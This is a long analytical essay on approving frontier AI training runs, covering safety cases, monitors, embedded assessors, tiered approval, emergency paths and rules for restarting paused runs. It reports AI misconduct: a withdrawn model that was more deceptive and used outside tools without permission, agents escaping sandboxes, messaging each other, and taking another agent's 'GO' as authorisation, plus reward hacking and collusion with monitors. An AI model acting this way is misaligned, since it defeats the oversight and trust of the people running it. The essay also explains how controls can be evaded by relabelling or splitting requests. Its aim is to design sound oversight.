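Anthropic's arrangement looks strongest because two people had to agree. But in October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan understood the models better than almost anyone, but he was also a senior leader of the research he was approving, like an engineer asked to approve code she helped write. Google DeepMind's policy gave a committee real authority over general release, but gave much less detail about who could overrule the committee.

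OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations made in the newer safety reviews, which come before internal use and before release, so the group's part may be optional. If it is, whoever decides which cases reach the group has more influence than its members.

### What the approver is given

The database engineer in Washington State had to fill in eighteen fields, while OpenAI's framework calls for two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the model's test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report sets out the ways severe harm could happen, the controls that address each one, how well those controls work, how much risk remains and what the authors don't know. An IT reviewer would also ask for a backout plan, but the Safeguards Report need not include one.

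A safety case requires more from its authors. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes it as a report that argues, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the agents will not damage any system outside the company. The company could support this by arguing that the agents have no route to the internet and that monitors would stop the run in time if the agents found one. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out.

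The argument that joins the claims is as important as the evidence. Suppose the agents have a 2 per cent chance of finding a way out during a run, and the monitors have a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

One careless configuration change might open the network and also cut the monitors off from their logs. The chance of an unnoticed escape would then be close to the chance of that one mistake. A list of safeguards would look the same whether or not their failures were independent, whereas a safety case has to explain why they are independent.

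OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines, on 28 September 2026. It recommends that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes the rigour of aviation hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the individual items. The right-hand column below goes beyond the guidelines and lists evidence that a careful approver might ask for.

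| Guideline | Evidence an approver could request |
|---|---|
| Use agents and people to clean the training data, so that training doesn't reward cheating | A sample of tasks, with the share that a tester could cheat on |
| Adjust the scoring to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | Known cheats from earlier runs, with the scores they would now earn |
| Track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level that blocks progress | The rate at each checkpoint, and the level as written before the run |
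| Keep automated scorers from seeing the chain of thought | A complete list of what the scorer receives |
| Attack the sandbox, and every service the model could touch, using checkpoints from frontier runs | The services attacked, the gaps found and the repairs |
| Keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage | A failed attempt by an administrator to delete one |
| Monitor live for misaligned actions, with high recall | The share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors caught |
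| Alert someone on call and pause the run automatically | The time from a planted alert to a stopped job |

The rule hides the chain of thought from the scorer because punishing a model for writing "I will cheat here" could teach it to cheat without writing it down, and the monitors would then lose their best evidence.

A monitor with high recall catches a large share of the real misbehaviour, but it can also raise more false alarms than staff can handle. Suppose a run produces a million transcripts, of which 100 contain something serious. A monitor with 95 per cent recall finds 95 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts, staff receive about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Staff who get such alerts all day may stop reading them, as Knight's staff ignored the 97 e-mails. An approver should therefore ask for the false alarm rate as well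 as the recall.

The item on whether the model recognises tests comes closest to a veto. Once someone has written down the blocking level, the run stops when the model reaches it, and no junior researcher has to object in a meeting. A chief executive who wants to continue then has to raise the blocking level, which leaves a record.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow every item and still have no safety case for pretraining a model or giving it to staff. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said its new requirements were slowing its releases.

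### Criticism of safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition suits a finished aeroplane with known routes and maintenance. Training keeps changing the system, so an argument about the model in the first week may be false by the fifth. A safety case for training therefore has to cover everything the model might become or, more realistically, expire at each checkpoint.

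The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, raises a more basic problem in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper argues that a list of worrying scenarios can never be complete, because frontier models may produce outcomes nobody could have expected. It criticizes safety frameworks in general, but the objection applies to any safety case that works by ruling out known routes to harm. OpenAI's board of reviewers in May would have had no entry for agents leaving each other messages on a shared internal service.

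Safety cases are still useful despite this objection. A developer can limit damage from unknown causes by cutting a whole cluster off from the internet, which works whichever trick the agents discover. An approver should give more weight to evidence of measures like this than to a long list of scenarios. But MIRI also wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits, and a case about one run's isolation doesn't provide that estimate.

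Established industries have had bad safety cases too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people who prepared and checked the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that has already booked the chips and announced a launch has an even stronger reason to assume that its run is safe. It would help to pay a separate team to write the case against the run, and to give the approver both that and the safety case.

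Outsiders also rarely see the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that current practices at many laboratories are too opaque for anyone to verify safety claims or decide who is liable after an accident. It proposes documentation rules drawn from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that more has to happen before they can substantially inform decisions.

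### Whether anyone refuses

A board that approves nearly every request may be careless, or it may deter people from submitting bad ones, so individual refusals are more informative than the approval rate. The clearest refusal at an AI company came in late September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

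So OpenAI can refuse to release a nearly finished product, and its safety staff can supply the reason. It is less clear that anyone exercised a veto. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Neither his account nor Jain's describes a senior person who wanted to release the model and was overruled. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the base model for further training and already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it gave up less than if it had abandoned the work altogether.

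The standard it applied was also easy to enforce, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed by comparison with its predecessor, and anyone can see that a score has dropped. The outside testers could not say whether GPT-6 Astra itself was safe. They had no such comparison to make, and OpenAI released that model. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last will stop a decline, but it allows any faults the last one had.

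Anthropic had gone further than most developers by committing in advance to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards could not manage the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

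Anthropic's reason was that if the more careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious argument because an AI company that stops may only move the danger elsewhere, whereas a bank that delays a migration doesn't cause its rival to make a worse one. Infocom reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which said it had borne the burden of its own pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

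But the new condition makes refusal least likely when companies are closely matched, which is when it is most needed. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause. The company that wants to continue also judges how far ahead it is. If five competing companies all adopted this rule, at most one would have to stop at any time, and only until the others caught up.

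Anthropic's actions since then reflect better on it than the wording does. It postponed its next pretraining run in November, when it was in a strong position and no incident had forced it to. In September, thezvi had judged that it had a clear edge among the most capable models. A company can evidently refuse a run without having pledged to, and a pledge doesn't guarantee refusal, because the company can delete it before it applies.

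### When the requester is in charge

IT change control assumes that the requester ranks no higher than the approver. A service owner can send back an engineer's patch, and if the service owner wants something reckless, the change manager can complain to the chief information officer. Escalation ends at the top of the company, where the person with the most to gain from an AI system also has the most power over its reviewers.

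Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants a helpful-only copy of its best model trained to plan campaigns against his critics. Under rules like OpenAI's 2025 framework, he has several ways to get it.

He can order the run. If he is entitled to make final decisions without the advisory group, he breaks no procedure by not consulting it. The board could reverse his decision, but only if someone tells the board.

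The person proposing a training run may be able to avoid the advisory group's review by calling the run an evaluation or a small fine-tuning job for an internal product. At OpenAI, the group decides doubtful cases, but only if someone tells it they are doubtful.

Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The framework doesn't protect them from removal. Leadership can also replace a difficult member without dismissing her by waiting for her term to end, and the other members will understand why she left.

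The approver can also change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews amendments to the framework, and leadership then decides on them, as it does on everything else. Some amendments have honest reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. But the same procedure would also let leadership amend the framework for dishonest reasons.

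The framework treats insiders as a threat and calls for strict limits on who can reach the most capable models, regular audits of that access, and separation of duties. Those rules would help against an employee who wanted to steal weights or misuse a model, but they don't restrain the people who grant the access.

A company's board may not be able to stop a chief executive who wants to go ahead with a run. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive because it had lost confidence in his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode shows that a board's legal power to overrule a chief executive can have little effect without the staff's support. It doesn't show what would happen if a chief executive ordered something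 plainly dangerous, because the dispute wasn't about a training run. Staff could also, in principle, refuse to work on a run that frightened them.

### Two approvers and a record

The simplest remedy is to require two approvers in separate reporting lines for the top tier. A head of research and a head of safety who both answer to the chief executive share a reporting line. To make the second approver independent of the chief executive, a committee of the board should appoint her, set her pay and have the sole power to dismiss her. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly makes a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and supervising a listed company's outside auditor.

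Technical controls can give the second approver real power. The job scheduler could require two digital keys before it releases chips for a top-tier run, and the storage system could require two before anyone copies the weights. The chief executive could still order an administrator to bypass the keys, but that order would be obviously improper.

Requiring more accomplices can make a secret run less likely to go ahead. Suppose the run needs a scheduler administrator, someone who controls the weights and someone who answers the monitoring alerts, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. But they won't decide independently if the chief executive has chosen them for their loyalty. Separate reporting lines matter because they make it harder for one person to choose everybody.

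Records that nobody can alter make a run harder to hide, though they don't stop it. OpenAI's guidelines propose write-once storage for agents' transcripts, mainly so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. A company could store approvals, changes to limits and administrators' commands the same way. It could also compute a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send it to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor would learn nothing about the research, but if the company later produced an edited log, the fingerprints wouldn't match. These measures protect only what the system recorded. An administrator could still start a job on machines that don't report to the log, so the auditor also has to compare the logs with an independent list of the company's chips and their power use.

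### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check afterwards whether colleagues followed the rules. Random sampling of training jobs works well for common carelessness and badly for rare abuse. If a company runs 3,000 jobs a month, five of them deliberately mislabelled, an auditor who samples 60 has a chance of about

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 per cent

of picking even one. She should therefore examine every job that touched the strongest model's weights or removed a safeguard, and sample only the rest.

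Her independence matters even more than her method. WorldCom, one of the frauds behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is a useful test because the wrongdoer was near the top. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had staff record ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated profits. Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, reported to him. When he asked her to postpone her work, she carried on and went to the chair of the board's audit committee. The company announced $3.8 billion of false entries in June 2002 and dismissed Sullivan.

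Cooper succeeded because she had a route around her boss and was willing to use it. The accountants who made the entries had mostly done as they were told. An AI company can provide such a route, but it can't count on having an employee who will use it. OpenAI lets any employee report possible violations of its framework, and staff may ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendations, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Those limits could easily apply to the runs that a chief executive would most want to hide.

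### Outside assessors inside the building

Embedded assessors work inside a company but for somebody else. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of such assessments. According to ITPro, it linked them to the voluntary White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi describes the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
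|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of the monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
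| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms contain some sensible protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

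Critics object to how much OpenAI controls. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they interview. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely agrees with thezvi's. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access.

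The four assessments are a weak check on insiders, more because of what they examine than because of the assessors' access. They examine how models behave, and as thezvi points out, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could thoroughly test whether a model deceives its users and never learn that five executives have a private copy. All four organisations can audit and report, but none can refuse a run.

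Still, these are credible organisations doing useful work, and OpenAI admitted them without being legally compelled to. The next agreements would be more valuable if they let an assessor pick a few approvals at random and follow each one from request to finished run. That takes less access than studying a whole model, and it would test the approvers as well as the model.

The government could instead do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a developer's proposals for regulation, suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Unlike a private assessor, a public inspector doesn't depend on the developer for repeat work. The paper adds that other obligations will have little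 force without a workable standard of liability for severe harm.

### The nuclear rule for changes

American nuclear plants have faced a version of this problem for decades. A plant has thousands of parts, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't approve every new pump. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, therefore lets the operator make some changes on its own authority and requires NRC permission for others.

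A nuclear plant operator checks each proposed change against the safety analysis that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already accepted. It answers eight questions, including whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident that the analysis covers, could create a different type of accident, or would depart from the approved method of calculation. If every answer is no and the plant's technical specifications don't need changing, the operator may go ahead. Otherwise it needs a licence amendment first. The operator must keep its written reasoning and, at least every two years, send the NRC a summary of the changes it made without an amendment.

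An AI developer under a similar rule might have to ask an outside regulator if a planned run or deployment met any of these conditions:

1. It would probably produce a model stronger, in any dangerous skill, than those the regulator had assessed.
2. It would give agents tools or network access that the accepted safety case did not cover.
3. It would remove or weaken a safeguard on which that case relied.
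4. It could cause a kind of incident that the case did not analyse.

Nightly fine-tuning of a customer-service model would not require a letter to anyone. The executives' helpful-only copy would meet the third condition, even though it needs little compute and has only five users. If five laboratories each had four top-tier runs a year, the regulator would receive 20 applications a year, which a small expert staff could handle.

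The operator still answers the questions itself, and even an honest operator can answer them wrongly and treat a major change as a smaller one. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, relying largely on 50.59 for the design changes. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked. Engineers found unexpected wear in the new generators, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing a chance to spot weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

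Unlike an AI regulator, a nuclear regulator can predict a reactor's behaviour from well-tested physics, so "an accident of a different type" has a fairly definite meaning. If asked whether a frontier training run could cause such an accident, an honest developer might have to answer yes nearly every time. The rule could still work because there are few frontier runs, but it would spare developers less paperwork than it spares nuclear operators.

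The main benefit of federal licensing is that it changes the position of people inside the company. A chief executive who overrules his advisory group is using a power that the company gave him. One who lies to a federal regulator, or starts a training run without a required licence, is breaking the law, and his staff can refuse him on that ground. He also can't replace the regulator's inspector. He could lobby the politicians who appoint the regulator, but that is slower and more public.

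### Agents that ask and agents that approve

More and more of the requests will come from AI agents. Suppose a company has 500 research agents and each submits six training jobs a day. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3,000 requests would take 500 hours a day, so the company would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. It would have to use templates for most jobs and automated reviewers for many of the rest.

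An agent's request needs a human sponsor who is answerable for it, and the scheduler should add up the chip-hours of all the agents under each sponsor. Otherwise a hundred agents working for one team could each request a small share of a large run and stay under the scheduler's limit. In July one OpenAI agent took another's "GO" as authorisation. An approval should therefore be a signed entry in a system that agents can read but not write to, so that they can check it is real.

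Automated reviewers have been unreliable in at least one important case. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators judged the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers, though a human reviewer with 90 seconds per request might do no better than the agents.

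A second automated reviewer helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a model approves 10 of every 100 bad requests, two independent reviewers with that error rate would both approve only one. But if both are copies of the same model, and a shared blind spot causes eight of the ten mistakes, both will approve at least eight. The problem is worse if the reviewer is also a copy of the model that made the request. OpenAI's framework lists collusion with oversight models among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards. A company should use a different model as reviewer, preferably from another developer, and test it with planted requests.

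Agents also weaken the protection that comes from needing accomplices. Today, a chief executive who wants a secret run has to persuade an administrator, who can refuse, resign or call a journalist. If agents hold the administrators' passwords, one instruction might be enough to start the run, approve it and mark the alerts as false. A company can program its agents to refuse such an order, but the chief executive can have them retrained. Both approvals for the top tier should therefore come from people, and no agent should hold either key.

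## A combined scheme tried on seven cases

An AI company could sort training runs by compute, capability and audience together, because each measure misses something on its own. The scheme below is an illustration devised for this comparison. No company or regulator uses it, and another designer could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

Every request, for a training run or a deployment, gets a score from 1 to 4 on each measure, and the highest score sets the tier:

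tier = max(compute score, capability score, audience score)

| Tier | Who approves | Compute added since the last review | Capability in the most dangerous skill | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody each time, if the request fits a template | Under 10^24 FLOP | Well below High | Nobody new |
| 2 | One qualified colleague from outside the project | 10^24 to 10^25 | Close to High | More of the company's staff |
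| 3 | A committee of research, security and safety staff | 10^25 to 10^26 | High, or nobody can rule it out | Outside testers, customers or the public |
| 4 | The committee, the company's board and an outside assessor, who must all agree | Over 10^26 | Critical, or nobody can rule it out | Anyone who downloads the weights |

The scheme takes its High and Critical thresholds from OpenAI and its upper compute limits from European and American law. It counts only the compute and audience that a request adds, but it considers the capability of the whole model. People who already use a model also count as gaining access if the request gives them a version with a safeguard removed.

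The amount of compute determines only who reviews a request, not whether it is approved. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same division, with capability and risk thresholds used to help decide on approval.

### Why the highest score and not the average

Suppose a request scores 4 on capability and 1 on everything else. With three measures the average is 2, so one colleague could approve it. Adding measures makes this worse. With *n* measures, the average is

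(4 + (*n* − 1)) ÷ *n* = 1 + 3/*n*

which is 1.75 for four measures and 1.5 for six. A company that carefully added more questions to its form would be making its most dangerous requests look safer. Under the highest-score rule, a new measure can raise a request's tier but never lower it.

The closest published match, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), uses the same rule. It sorts AI systems into three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work, and assigns each system the highest tier that any of four measures indicates. The measures are capability; the consequences of failure in the field where people use the system; the system's declared purpose combined with its safety record; and autonomy, which ranges from answering single prompts to acquiring resources and creating other agents.

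A real weakness of the illustrative scheme is that it doesn't measure autonomy. It would give a middling model with broad network access a 2, although the July incident showed that risk depends heavily on what agents can reach. A company that adopted the scheme should add autonomy as a fourth score.

The highest-score rule can also send requests to more reviewers than they need. If each of three scores has an independent 10 per cent chance of being too high, 27 per cent of requests will have at least one inflated score, and some of those will get unnecessary reviews. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of these errors, but it makes sense to accept the extra reviews because each takes a few days, while missing a necessary review could do far more harm.

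### The seven requests

Suppose a company's strongest model is rated Critical for hacking, and the company has seven requests to consider. The table's last column gives the tier that a rounded average would have produced.

| Request | Compute | Capability | Audience | Tier | Tier by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly fine-tuning of a weak customer-service model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretraining a new model with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
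| Reinforcement learning with tools on the strongest model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A copy of the strongest model without refusals, for five staff | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Urgently tightening the strongest model's misuse filter | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Switching that filter off to end an outage | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Restarting the paused reinforcement learning run | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The nightly fine-tuning belongs in tier 1 only because a committee already considered the model when customers first got it. The committee could also have approved a template then, of the kind described earlier, which would no longer apply if the team switched to a stronger starting model. The template should also expire after a year, because the work would take too long to reach the compute threshold for another review. A run on 64 chips for two hours uses about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP at the utilisation assumed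 earlier, so nightly runs would take 17 years to reach 10^24.

The pretraining run scores 3 on capability because, in this example, the company's strongest model built with similar methods and compute is rated High. Under the average rule, one colleague could have approved this $86 million run alone. If the company had changed its methods and nobody could rule out Critical, the run would go to tier 4. The committee would mostly ask how the company will protect the weights and at which checkpoints it will test. Its approval covers only pretraining, so the team has to come back before it starts reinforcement learning.

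Reinforcement learning with tools on the strongest model is the kind of work that went wrong at OpenAI. A 100-day run may involve hundreds of jobs, so the board and the assessor can't approve each one, but they can approve a plan that lists the tools, the network access, the total chip-hours and the test results that would stop the run. Engineers can then restart jobs after a hardware failure without asking anyone, as long as they stay within the plan.

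The two rules differ most on the copy without refusals. It uses no training compute if the company already has such a version, and it adds five users. If the scores are averaged, it needs one signature, which the five could probably get from a friend. The other rule puts it in tier 4, where they have to explain to a board and an outsider what they want it for. Testers need such copies for every new model, so the company could ask once for approval of a testing programme with named people, logs and an end date. A request from executives for a private copy for other purposes would not fit that programme. The executives might not ask for approval, and then only controls on the weights themselves, such as the two keys described earlier, would stop them.

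### An emergency path that runs one way

Suppose that late on a Saturday the company's monitors detect customers using a new trick to get working attack code out of its strongest model. An engineer can block the trick within the hour by making the misuse filter stricter. Her request scores 4 on capability, so under the scheme she would have to wait for a board meeting while customers keep using the trick. The scheme needs an emergency path like the one IT departments use.

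However, ITIL's emergency class depends on urgency alone, and switching the filter off can be just as urgent. Suppose the filter crashes and, as it should, blocks every answer. Customers can't work, and the company is losing money. The quickest repair is to bypass the filter, and an IT manager who thought of it as just another broken component would approve that as an emergency change.

The model would still refuse many dangerous requests by itself. In its announcement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking. An attacker who made 20 different attempts against that model with no filter would get through at least once with a probability of

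1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83 per cent

if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't quite, because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse a similar one, but a determined attacker can make far more than 20.

The emergency path should therefore allow only steps that reduce risk. The engineer on call could, on her own authority, make the filter stricter, close accounts, cut a network connection or stop a run. Nobody could use the path to loosen a filter, add tools, widen access or start anything. A second person would check each step within a day, and the step would lapse after a week unless the proper tier approved it.

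The company should plan for the outage in advance. When the board approves the release, it can also approve a fallback, such as moving customers to a weaker model whenever the filter fails. Switching to the fallback is then a tier 1 step. If there is no fallback, the service stays down until someone repairs the filter or all three approvers agree to run without it.

Anthropic has a similar rule. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a web article that mocks the company's proposals, a new frontier model must wait 14 days before it helps with research on its successors, but safety work is exempt. The exemption covers a type of work, though, and much research can pass for safety work. For example, finding security flaws protects a company's systems but also teaches a model to attack other people's.

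### Which steps reduce risk?

The main objection to a one-way path is that staff may not know whether a step raises or lowers risk. Knight's engineers thought they were reducing risk when they removed the new code from seven servers. CrowdStrike's engineers would have said the same of their faulty update, which was meant to detect attacks.

Some useful steps don't look like safety measures. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Anyone deciding in February whether the correction needed an urgent release would have said no.

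Even stopping something can do harm. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a customer's database, the customer may end up with two incomplete databases. A stricter filter may refuse requests from a hospital's security staff during an attack. A chief executive could "tighten" a filter so that the model stops answering questions about a lawsuit against his company.

The company can reduce the problem by judging a step by what it does, not by its purpose. A step qualifies if it only removes access, tools, computing power or abilities, staff can undo it, and monitoring and logs keep running. Knight could have used the path to switch its router off, but not to put old code back on the servers, because that started different software. A stricter filter qualifies, but the engineer should apply it to 1 per cent of traffic first, as CrowdStrike should have done. The executive's filter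 also qualifies, at least for a few hours, and only the second person's check the next day would catch it.

If two people on call disagree about whether a step qualifies, the step should wait for normal approval unless it is a complete stop. A complete stop occasionally does damage, but it is the only action whose effects the company can predict fairly easily.

### Restarting a paused run

Under a one-way path, anyone on call can pause a run but not resume it. A request to resume gets the same tier as the original run, because the model is at least as capable as before and something has already gone wrong.

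The approvers need to know what evidence would satisfy them. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises how OpenAI restored its staff's access to the model built for very long tasks. OpenAI replayed the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These results are relevant, but OpenAI had not published the standard they had to meet. The post asks companies to publish their criteria before they need them. Its literature review found many numerical thresholds for stopping and almost none for continuing.

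The post points to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets a higher bar for resuming a run than for stopping it. A company might pause a run when test agents escape in 2 of 100 attempts, and resume only after 300 attempts without an escape. By the formula for standard changes, that result puts the escape rate below about 1 per cent. If the two bars were the same, a run near the limit could stop and restart every few days because of chance variation in test results.

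Under a strict restart rule, an engineer who knows that pressing the stop button will bring in the board may wait for more evidence first. The company could allow a quick restart after a false alarm if two people in separate reporting lines agree that it was false and nobody has changed the model, the tools or the safeguards. Any change would require a full review. A team in a hurry might call a real alarm false to get this exception, so an auditor should examine every use.

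### What the waiting costs

If a run with 20,000 chips stood idle for 5.5 days, the average wait for the weekly board described earlier, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the delay would cost

20,000 × 24 × 5.5 × $2 ≈ $5.3 million

or about 6 per cent of the cost of the 90-day pretraining run. It would cost nothing in chips if the review took place while the team was still preparing its data and testing its code, which takes longer than 5.5 days. An early review also makes it cheaper to change the plan. A company that files its requests on the day the chips become free has chosen to pay for the delay.

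Overlap is harder for a restart because pauses are unplanned. Leaving the example's cluster idle for eleven days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, would cost $10.6 million, minus whatever the company saved by using the chips for other approved work.

Accidents cost money too. Fortune reports that experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation of the July attack at between $4 million and $15 million. If a $5.3 million review could only prevent a $15 million investigation, it would have to succeed more than a third of the time to pay for itself. For a $500 million accident, the break-even chance would fall to about 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how often such a committee would succeed, so a company can't know whether a review would pay for itself. It can make this matter less by overlapping the review with the preparation.

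AI companies have accepted delays much longer than 5.5 days. Anthropic put back its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, about eight times as long. Dario Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A company could use its chips for other work during that wait, but its research would slow. This would hurt the company most if its rivals didn't have to wait.

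### Splitting and relabelling

People who want a lower tier will try to split a request or rename it. The scheduler can already add up the compute of every job that descends from the same checkpoint. The scheme also needs a running total of users, or a team could add 50 a week, calling each addition a small pilot, until the whole company had access.

Ansari lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold, citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it has already trained, or use more computing power when the model answers. The first three methods start from an earlier model, so the capability floor described earlier covers them. The floor should apply to distillation too, with the teacher counting as the earlier model. To cover the last method, testers have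 to let the model reason for as long and try as many times as its users could.

Relabelling needs a different defence, which is to base the tier on facts that the scheduler and the storage system can record, such as whether a job changes weights, which checkpoint it loads and whether the model can run commands. An evaluation in which the strongest model runs commands then gets the same tier as training that model with the same tools. Toh and Jain have a good rule that a stated purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so a developer cannot get a lower tier by calling a frontier model educational. They also move a system up a tier provisionally when its developer has not supplied the safety evidence. Under that rule, a team that leaves the test results off its form would face a stricter review.

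The requester shouldn't choose the scores either. A colleague from another team should fill them in, and an auditor should rescore a random sample each month.

### Published proposals

Few published proposals sort individual training runs into tiers. Most either specify who may use a finished model or set one threshold above which everything needs review.

Toh and Jain propose tiers of access to AI systems. Anyone could use systems in the lowest tier anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use those in the highest, without being able to download the weights. Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify each system's tier, because no one verifies the tiers that developers assign themselves, and legal thresholds are slow and coarse. The illustrative scheme leaves scoring to the company except at the top level, which is quicker but easier to abuse.

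*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing regulation in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As the risks rose, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually particular runs might need government approval in advance, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments do. This gives regulators time to learn, but it works only if they move to the next stage before an accident forces them to.

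*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, evaluators inside each company, the waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further. Anthropic has adopted some of these voluntarily. Representative Greg Casar considers slowing down insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

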